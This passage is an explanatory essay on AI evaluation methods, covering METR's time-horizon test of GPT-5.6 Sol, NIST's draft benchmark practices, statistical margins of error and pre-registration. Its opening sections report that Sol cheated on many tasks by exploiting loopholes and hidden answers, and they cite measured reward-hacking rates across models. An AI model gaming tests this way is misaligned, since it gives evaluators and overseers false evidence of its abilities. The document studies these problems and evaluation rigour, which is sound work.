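Even so, METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon measurement did little to support it, and accepting it means partly trusting OpenAI's figures.

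### What a fixed scoring rule can settle

A company would prefer the 270-hour figure if it wanted to sell Sol as a programmer that can work for long stretches, and the 11.3-hour figure if it wanted to show that the model was below a danger threshold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Under the most generous rule, Sol would have been far ahead of both.

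Fixing the scoring rule in advance prevents people with a stake in the result from making this choice. METR already had a standard rule, and it also published the results under alternative rules, so readers could see how much the rule mattered. Changing the rule moved the success rate by four percentage points in the refund example, but here it could change the task length in the result from a day or two to nearly seven working weeks.

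But registering any of the three rules before the test wouldn't have shown which one measured the right thing. If the test is meant to measure the ability to complete long software tasks by legitimate means, counting every cheating attempt as a failure is probably too harsh, because a stolen answer doesn't show whether Sol could have done the work.

This rule also mixes ability with honesty, so two equally able models will get different horizons if one cheats more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the startup Gray Swan, reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests used Gray Swan's own 25 scenarios, so the rates may not apply to METR's tasks.

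Counting cheating as success overstates an agent's ability to carry out long projects, because few real projects that take a hundred hours have a finished answer hidden in a file. The rule makes more sense if the worry is an agent that will use any means to reach its goal, which is closer to what the 2024 protocol was for. Getting around restrictions is a useful skill for such an agent, and a successful exploit is evidence of it. But the exploit is still poor evidence that the agent could carry out a long project.

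Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated is neutral only if it cheated about as often on tasks it could do honestly as on tasks it couldn't. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, discarding those runs removed many of its likely failures and made it look more capable than it was.

The 11.3 hours is perhaps best read as a rough, conservative estimate of what Sol could do without cheating. Even that holds only if METR caught nearly all the cheating, because an exploit that reviewers miss counts as a success under every rule.

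Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give better evidence. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator's plan could set a maximum cheating rate, above which the team must fix the tests before publishing a headline number. That would be more useful than a rule that produces a number even when it means little.

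### New tasks and remaining doubts

METR has since moved towards using a wider range of evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. It mainly assessed whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic and whether the new model would do so.

Outside critics have questioned the time horizon itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends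 reading horizons together with diagnostic plots that help assess their construct validity.

Benchmark results also may not carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that benchmarks imply time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because he extrapolates the benchmark horizons from another index and adjusts OpenAI's figure himself. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and says its own tasks are much cleaner than real work.

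METR published a revised set of tests on 20 November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

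A model can't pass a test like that by finding a hidden answer key. But the score now depends on the opinions of a few METR employees, and the 2024 protocol tried to minimise that kind of judgement.

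## Government guides: NIST's draft practices and the International Network's document

METR wrote its protocol for one danger and a small number of powerful models. Most evaluators do more routine work. For example, a tax-software company might run someone else's benchmark to find out which of five models answers tax questions best. Two government documents from 2026 offer guidance for this work. NIST published draft practices in January, and in July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *Best Practice* document, which builds on NIST's draft.

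### NIST's draft practices

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that works with AI companies to test frontier models. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment. In an automated evaluation, a program or another language model marks the answers. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The practices are voluntary, and NIST describes them as preliminary. CAISI asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging.

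The draft has three parts, and the first covers objectives and the choice of benchmarks. Evaluators write down what they want to measure and how people will use the result (practice 1.1). A company choosing a chatbot may care most about average performance, but someone assessing a serious risk may want to know a model's best or worst performance. Evaluators then select benchmarks and record whether each one measures the property directly or is only a proxy for it (1.2). They also consider whether the model may have seen the questions in training, a problem called contamination. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI considers benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well for tasks that are subjective or fast-changing, or that a person and an AI system do together.

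The second part covers running the test. CAISI proposes four principles for designing the procedure (2.1): comparability between models, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. These can conflict. Tuning the prompts separately for each model reveals more of what each can do, but it costs more and makes the comparison less direct. Evaluators also choose settings such as the number of tries per question and whether the model can use the internet. CAISI treats internet access as especially important because a model that can search may find the answers online. Other practices cover the evaluation software, tracking results (2.3) and debugging (2.4).

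In the third part, evaluators analyse and report the results. CAISI wants them to give standard errors or confidence intervals (3.1). It notes that scores vary randomly because a model may answer the same question differently next time, and because a different set of questions would produce a different score. CAISI also warns that the calculated uncertainty may leave out the effects of prompt format and test conditions. It encourages evaluators to consider releasing the result for each question as well as the average, and lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice (3.2). Finally, evaluators limit their claims to what the benchmark supports (3.3). For example, they could report that a model got 71% of these 500 tax questions right, give or take 4 points, but not that it understands tax law.

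No final version of AI 800-2 had turned up by early October 2026, and the Network's July document still cites the January draft. Calling it a NIST standard therefore overstates its status, and even the final version would be voluntary. In August, NIST (2026) released a separate evaluation draft, AI 200-2, with comments open until 6 October. It introduces the "TEVV-Athlon" (from test, evaluation, verification and validation), which ANSI describes as a method for organisations to build their own evaluations. This may help teams that can't find a suitable benchmark.

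### What the commenters wanted

CAISI accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March and does not plan to publish them. The only comments available are those that commenters released themselves, so they may not be typical. No reply from NIST had turned up by October.

The most detailed of these comments is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents. They think evaluators focus too much on accuracy, and they want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. Suppose two agents each score 70% on 100 tasks. Agent A completes the same 70 tasks every time, while agent B has a 70% chance of completing each task. If each agent attempts all the tasks five times, agent A will complete 70 of them every time, but agent B will complete only about 17 every time. A company can avoid giving agent A the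 30 tasks it fails, but it can't do the same with agent B, which could fail any of them.

The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or how well it copes with changed wording, altered data and technical faults
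- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause

For models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with genuine faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded the request.

The researchers recommend that, at a minimum, repeated runs be a basic requirement. CAISI's draft treats the number of tries mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The argument for repetition is strong, because a single run can't distinguish agent A from agent B. The rest of the proposal would be expensive, since costs multiply quickly with five runs under several conditions. The researchers are also recommending their own framework, based on what they call preliminary findings from a limited set of benchmarks.

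Their work also shows that errors in an answer key can distort a reliability measure. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some agents looked overconfident because they confidently gave correct answers that the key marked wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for nearly every agent.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations made a different criticism in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to potential buyers. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when the team chooses what to measure. A team that doesn't include discrimination in its objectives can carry out every later practice well and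 still miss it.

The coalition wants evaluators to test for disparate treatment, where a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. It also wants tests for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group even if the model appears to treat everyone alike. It asks NIST to support new benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and employment, and to advise evaluators on what to do when they discover harm. Some of its other requests, such as mandatory monitoring after deployment, go well beyond a voluntary guide to benchmarks, but the request about objectives would fit easily into practice 1.1.

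In the housing test, staff who checked the raw data by hand also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The National Fair Housing Alliance also realised that the provider of the judge model could withdraw it, which would break the evaluation. The letter comes from people who tried to use the draft, but it contains no figures from the test, so readers can't tell how common the problems were.

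*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organisation called The Box Commons, bears more directly on assurance. It recommends that NIST address evaluation for certification and acknowledge non-technical readers, because regulators and insurers increasingly use evaluation results. An insurer who reads "71%, give or take 4 points" needs to know what the 4 points cover, and evaluators often don't say.

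### Two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a fuller treatment of this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model performs on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would perform on all the questions similar to those in the set.

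Suppose a model tries each of 200 questions 10 times and gets 1,400 of the 2,000 answers right, or 70%. An evaluator who treats all 2,000 answers as independent will calculate this margin of error at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 0.020

That is about 2 points. But the model may give the same answer every time it sees a question, so that it is always right on 140 questions and always wrong on 60. The nine extra tries then add no information about how it would do on other questions. If the 200 questions are a sample from a larger pool, the margin is:

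1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

The correct margin is therefore about 6.4 points, more than three times as wide.

Most models fall somewhere between perfect consistency and answering every question with the same 70% chance. To handle these cases, let B be the variance between questions, which arises because the model finds some easier than others. Let W be the variance within questions, which arises because it doesn't always give the same answer. With n questions and k tries at each, the margins are:

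Benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(W / nk)

Generalised accuracy: 1.96 × √(B / n + W / nk)

When each answer is either right or wrong, B and W add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here. The results for 200 questions and 10 tries are:

| How the model reaches 70% | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same result on each question | 0 | ±6.4 points |
| Half the variance between questions, half within | ±1.4 points | ±4.7 points |
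| A 70% chance on every question | ±2.0 points | ±2.0 points |

Extra tries soon stop narrowing the margin for generalised accuracy. In the middle row, unlimited tries would reduce it only from 4.7 points to 4.5, but doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 3.3.

Keller and colleagues tested these ideas on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report* explains that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could then truthfully announce that its model had beaten a rival on the benchmark, even though it lacked good evidence that the model would do better on similar questions.

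The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid margin of error for generalised accuracy, but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST leaves the choice between the two measures to the evaluator, who should state which one the score represents.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version, p is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly:

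log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

If a model has an ability of 1 and a question has an easiness of 0, the chance of a correct answer is about 73%. For a harder question with an easiness of −2, the chance is about 27%. The evaluator treats the easiness values as random draws from a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates how widely they vary. Averaging the chance of a correct answer over that distribution gives an estimate of generalised accuracy.

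In the study, GLMMs gave similar scores to the simpler methods but with narrower margins. They also estimated how hard each question was for the 22 models. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. Such estimates can help an evaluator find bad questions, since a question that nearly every model gets wrong may be very hard or have a mistake in its answer key.

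A GLMM can also separate the variance between questions from the variance across repeated attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. The models were more consistent on repeated attempts at the table questions than at the argument questions, but their performance varied more between questions on the table task. The Princeton researchers asked CAISI to add this breakdown to practice 3.1 about six weeks after NIST had published a method for it.

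The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulty. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but it's harder to check whether the questions are a fair sample of any wider set. GPQA-Diamond contains questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so it isn't a random sample of graduate science. A margin of 6 points accounts for random variation in drawing questions from a pool of similar ones, but not for the difference between those questions and the ones a company's customers will ask.

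### The International Network's sequence

The Network's guide has close ties to NIST's draft. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network's members and industry representatives in San Diego to identify good practices for automated evaluation. NIST described the resulting consensus in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts, including AI 800-2. The agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent confirmation that the advice works. The Network's guide does add advice, particularly on elicitation, for third-party evaluators, who test AI systems they did not develop.

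The sequence starts with the reason for the evaluation and a precise definition of the construct, including what it excludes. The team then surveys existing benchmarks, reading some of the questions where possible, and checks for saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them. It also decides whether automatic grading is suitable. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour properties that are easy for a machine to mark, at the expense of those they care about.

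Next, the team designs the procedure and carries out elicitation. Every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts can sometimes differ. If the purpose is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits only one of them is a poor test of the others. The team then writes the code, numbers each version, and does small runs before a full one. It labels the logs to separate debugging runs from the final run. Without these records, an outsider can't check whether the published result came from the first full run or a later one.

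Debugging continues throughout. People read transcripts, compare the automatic judge with human graders on a representative sample, and look for signs that a provider is serving a faulty copy of the model. To detect a faulty copy, the Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is practical, but if evaluators look for bugs only when their results differ from the developer's, their scores will tend to move towards the developer's, which weakens the reason for hiring a third party. They could reduce this risk by checking some of the matching results just as thoroughly.

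All this takes time and money, and the Network acknowledges that it is still unclear which practices a small evaluator should put first.

### Holding back questions for the final test

The Network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation to tune a test and report the result on the same questions. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

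- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set of 70–80%, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which the team leaves alone until tuning is complete and then uses for the reported result

For more detail on the split, the Network refers readers to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), though the post doesn't give percentages. UK AISI wrote the protocol as a checklist so that its teams working on different dangers would run their experiments in the same way. The checklist's main elements include setting a baseline, choosing a type of analysis, running a pilot and preventing test data from leaking into the tuning. Researchers report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

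UK AISI has good reason to put so much work into elicitation, since research it cites found that better elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. But the institute describes elicitation as partly a craft, and treats the more intuitive parts of its checklist as evolving norms.

The Network's percentages can be costly for a small benchmark. With 100 questions, a team might use 5 for exploration, 70 for tuning and 25 for evaluation. At a score of 50%, the margin would be:

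1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.196

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, a range too wide to be of much use. Using all 100 questions would have given a margin of about 10 points. Repeating the 25 questions helps only if the model's answers vary from one try to the next. For a margin of 5 points, the team needs about 384 evaluation questions, which means a benchmark of roughly 1,540 questions if a quarter of them are set aside for evaluation.

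The split is worth keeping even when questions are scarce. In the earlier example of twenty useless prompts, choosing the best one on 100 questions inflated the score by about 9 points. That is less than the 20-point margin of error here, but the evaluator can report the margin, and the error it describes can go in either direction. Choosing a prompt without the split always biases the score upward, and the margin of error doesn't include that bias.

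Changing the proportions is a better answer for many small benchmarks. Choosing between a few prompts may not take as much data as training a model. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes in the same footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. With 25 questions for tuning and 70 for evaluation, the margin would fall to about 12 points, though the team would have less evidence for its choice of prompt.

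The team could also use cross-validation, in which it tunes on four fifths of the questions, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every question. This uses all the questions but requires five rounds of tuning. Because each round may end with a different prompt, the result describes the tuning method more than any one version of the test.

### What the Network left out

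The Network limited its guide to existing tests with automatic grading, and mostly to tests of capability. It excluded:

- the interpretation of results
- agentic tests
- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards
- the design of new evaluations
- tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- expert assessments of specialised work
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, which use long, messy tasks in realistic settings

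For anyone who has to rely on an evaluation, the guide's most serious omission is how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow the whole guide and give a client a score of 64% with a correct margin of error, and both would have no guidance on whether 64% was good enough. A precise definition of the construct helps a little, because it limits what the evaluator can claim. But interpretation can be most of the problem. For example, METR had detailed records of how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and still couldn't settle on a time horizon.

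The guide also doesn't fit the tests behind many of the most serious safety claims. An agent that might delete files or spend money needs an agentic test, and a model that might reveal dangerous information under pressure needs red-teaming. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to METR's protocol, among others, for the rest. The Network may cover some of these areas in later publications.

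Starting with automated tests is reasonable, since new evaluators will probably run them first. The risk is that a company advertises a model as "tested to international best practice" and customers assume that somebody has tested its safeguards.

### Tuning under a fixed plan

The Network mentions pre-registration only in the guide's glossary, where it calls it best practice and describes a demanding version in which the team writes, reviews and approves its experiments and draft reports before starting work on the model. Nothing in the main sequence requires this. Pre-registration also seems to conflict with elicitation, because it is meant to stop a team from changing the test in response to results, which a team doing elicitation does repeatedly.

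The two are compatible if the team registers how it will search for a good configuration without fixing the final prompt in advance. A plan could specify how the questions are split into tuning and evaluation sets, which settings the team may change, the scoring rule, and a limit of 40 configurations or five working days, whichever comes first. It could also commit the team to the configuration that scores highest on the tuning set. After the search, the team deposits that configuration with a second time stamp and runs it once on the evaluation set. Readers can then see that the team chose the prompt before it knew the final score.

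Existing protocols contain parts of this arrangement. The AI Security Institute leaves the final prompts out of its advance plans, and Carro and colleagues let teams adjust a registered plan after a pilot. In 2024, METR told evaluators not to correct genuine failures once the test had begun, but let them correct spurious ones, such as those caused by a broken tool.

The exception for spurious failures is sensible, but someone has to decide which failures qualify after seeing them. An evaluator who wants a high score will blame more failures on broken tools than one who doesn't. The plan can limit this bias by listing the kinds of fault the team will correct and requiring the team to look for faults in successful runs too.

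The team should also publish a log of everything it tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested and whether they shared their model and prompt specifications in advance. If a study wasn't registered, it advises reviewers to expect thorough robustness checks, a full account of the search, and results presented as exploratory or preliminary. Trying more configurations doesn't bias the final score if the evaluation set was separate, but the number still matters because a score of 40% after three prompts is much weaker evidence of a model's limits than 40% after three hundred.

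These safeguards fail if the team dislikes the final score and resumes tuning. The evaluation set is then part of the tuning set, and the team needs new questions. The same thing happens more slowly when a developer reuses one evaluation set for successive models and keeps the changes that raise the score.

Registration also doesn't guarantee that the team tried hard enough, since a developer that wanted a low score could register a budget of three prompts and follow the plan. Publishing the tuning score after each attempt would make this easier to spot. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the model can probably do better than its final result.

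## Does registering a plan in advance work?

Suppose a company wants to show that a new safety instruction makes its chatbot give fewer dangerous answers, but the instruction actually does nothing. Each time the company tests a version of it, there is a 5% chance that luck alone will produce a statistically significant improvement. If the company tests 20 versions, each on its own set of questions, the chance of at least one false success is:

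1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The company can publish the successful test and leave out the rest, and every number in its report will be correct. Researchers call this p-hacking, after the p-value, a common measure of statistical significance. The 64% chance of at least one false positive assumes that the 20 results are independent. If the company reuses the same questions, the results will tend to rise and fall together and the chance will be lower, but usually still well above 5%.

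A reader who knows about all 20 tests can bring the overall chance of a false success back to about 5% by accepting only results that would occur by luck 0.25% of the time. Or the company can register the winning version and test it once more on new questions, where the chance of it succeeding again by luck is only 5%. Neither remedy works if the company runs all 20 tests in private and then registers the winner as if it were the only one.

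### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have the most experience with registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Before publication, none of the earlier teams had registered their trials, while all the later teams had done so on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where they had to declare their main outcome.

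The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the other measurements in the later trials. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half the trials could have reported a success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop. The later trials used a placebo about as often as the earlier ones, so the drop wasn't due to more frequent comparisons with existing drugs. A shift to outcomes that are harder to change doesn't seem to explain it either. Many of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the death rate. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack,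 about 7 of the 13 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

Still, registration may not account for the whole change. Every trial in the later group was registered and none in the earlier group was, so the effect of registration is hard to separate from anything else that changed around 2000. Regulators had been approving fewer new heart drugs since about 1998, and better routine care may have left less for a new drug to add. ClinicalTrials.gov didn't open until 2000, when 18 of the 25 later trials already had funding, so many of those teams must have registered partway through. Very large trials also often find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that the treatment did significantly better on the main outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials.

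### A plan needs someone to check it

Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. In 2015, the COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, began checking every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough that the team sent the journal a correction letter. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes in the plans, and each added about five outcomes without labelling them as new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

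These were prestigious journals, and the plans were public. Registration made it possible to catch the switches, but apparently few editors or reviewers had compared the papers with the plans.

Psychologists turned to registration after finding that many of their published results did not replicate. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of published experiments, 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Some journals responded by introducing registered reports. The journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data and, if it accepts the plan, commits to publishing the paper whatever the result.

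In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may arise because researchers often use registered reports to retest findings they already doubt. But it is hard to believe that honest predictions would be right 96% of the time.

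Simply depositing a plan may do much less. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects. The outside review and promise to publish that come with a registered report may matter more than the time stamp. Most proposals for AI require only the time stamp, including PREP-Eval, which places registration at the end of phase 3.

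### Trying it in AI

The evidence from AI is thinner, partly because hardly any benchmarks have a recorded registration. For *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) gave six PhD students in machine learning a two-part form and watched them use it in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. They filled in the first part of the form before training a model and the second before opening the test data.

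In the first part, researchers define the problem, and their definition can affect the result more than their choice of model. In earlier work on social media, Hofman had shown that a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, which is easy because few posts do. The model explained only about 35% of the variation when the task was to predict the number of re-posts. Several of the students would probably have tried both kinds of task and kept the one with the better result if they hadn't had to choose one on the form in advance.

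Hofman and colleagues then asked what the students would do if their score on the test data was disappointing. Three of the six said they would adjust the model and use the test data again, which could make the final score too optimistic, even though they had just spent more than an hour with a form designed to prevent this. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, concluded in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that "it's still an honor system" and that treating registration as a stamp of good science is dangerous. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it shows how people misunderstand registration but not whether the form improves results.

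Michelle Vaccaro of MIT wrote *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* for researchers who study AI agents the way psychologists study people. She tested nine models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations produced a stronger effect than people usually show, while others produced no effect or the opposite effect. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all three show anchoring, and make the finding sound robust.

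Her template asks for the exact version of each model, the full prompts, the treatment of refusals, and the number of prompts and models tried before registering. It also allows changes if the researcher writes the rule for them beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The 2,430 combinations are good evidence of the problem, but there is no comparable evidence yet that the template solves it.

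### Running the test before registering it

A large heart trial takes years and thousands of patients, so nobody can run one in secret first to learn the result. But an evaluator can ask a chatbot 400 questions in an afternoon, often for a few dollars. If the score is good, the evaluator can then write a plan, register it, run the test again and get nearly the same score. The time stamp will be genuine and the second run will follow the plan exactly, so the registration won't reveal that there was a first run.

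The economist John Horton and his colleagues think this makes registration fairly pointless. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because nothing else discourages researchers from searching for the result they want. She is right that the need is greater, but that doesn't make registration work better. Her template also requires researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. This makes lying riskier and may remind honest researchers not to look at results early, but readers still have to take the researcher's word for it.

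Outside reviewers can make it harder to register a plan after seeing the results by asking for changes to the plan, but how much this helps depends on the changes. Suppose a company tried 20 safety instructions and picked the one that scored best by chance. A reviewer who insists on new test questions will probably expose the false result, but one who only asks for a clearer definition of "dangerous" probably won't.

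A journal can reject a registered report, but few reviewers could make an AI company redesign a test a week before a product launch. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried this kind of review, assessing plans before the researchers ran their studies. Hofman and colleagues note that registered reports are harder to organise than ordinary registration because someone has to find qualified reviewers.

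### Registering for the next model

Researchers can't secretly run a test on a model they don't have. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas and Kristina Gligorić of Johns Hopkins University and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon, bases a protocol on this. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models and register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the study on the first eligible model to come out.

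The protocol is for researchers who use language models to label data, not for evaluators who measure what a model can do. Thomas and her colleagues tested it on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share written by AI was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a claim that a diet begun between the two days had worked would be false.

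The team tried 11 configurations, which included leading prompts, more random text generation and batches of ten items, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. It then checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model:

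| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these results come from models that were already released when the team registered its study. The registered test was much smaller. Seven configurations had hacked the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards.

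Many of the diary hacks may have been luck. Stopping a lucky result is still useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the protocol would stop a carefully tuned prompt. About 24% of all usable diary results reached the 53% bar, and 27% of the hacks carried over to the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of runs.

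The peer reviews are better evidence on tuning. About 12% of those results met the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so some configurations seem to have had a lasting effect. Across the two tasks, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks by a hypothetical researcher who chose the configuration strategically, for example by picking the one with the most past successes.

Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not have been enough to prevent hacking. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who was free to search could have found one that worked. The median wait for a newer model is only about ten days from a randomly chosen registration date.

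In AI evaluation, registering a plan in advance best suits outsiders who write their plans before they get access to a new model, as the AI Security Institute does. It doesn't restrain the developer, whose staff can query the model long before its release. It also doesn't help a hospital that wants to know about the model it already has, because a test of the next model doesn't measure the current one. The hospital's evaluator could, however, use the next model to grade the answers, which would make it harder to pick a lenient grader.

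### Questions the evaluator hasn't seen

Keeping the test questions from the company works even if it has had the model for months. Organisers of machine-learning competitions often do something similar by keeping the correct answers and scoring the predictions that teams send in. For an AI evaluation, an independent organisation could write or select the questions after the company registers its plan. The company's private tests would then give it little advantage, because a safety instruction that had won by luck would have the same 5% chance on the new questions as any other useless instruction.

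The protection weakens with use, because a company learns something about the questions from every score. A company that can submit 50 versions of its chatbot can choose the one that happens to suit the questions. A company that runs the model on its own servers may also be able to see the questions when they arrive and prepare for them next time. Good questions can also be hard to produce. Writing 400 new sums is easy, but METR struggled to produce enough long tasks for the best agents.

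### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically recover the text of a detailed plan from its fingerprint. A team can therefore publish the hash of its plan, keep the plan secret, and reveal it after the test. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This could be useful for evaluations involving biological weapons, for example, where the questions may be too dangerous to publish.

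PRML, a tool whose developer is raising money on Manifund, records nine fields of an evaluation plan in a file, hashes the file with the standard SHA-256 method, and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The developer says this proves that "the bar was locked first", but not that the result is correct.

A matching hash with a reliable time stamp proves that the plan's exact text existed by that time, but not that the test hadn't already been run. A team could run the test on Monday, hash its plan on Tuesday, and have the same proof as a team that hadn't started testing.

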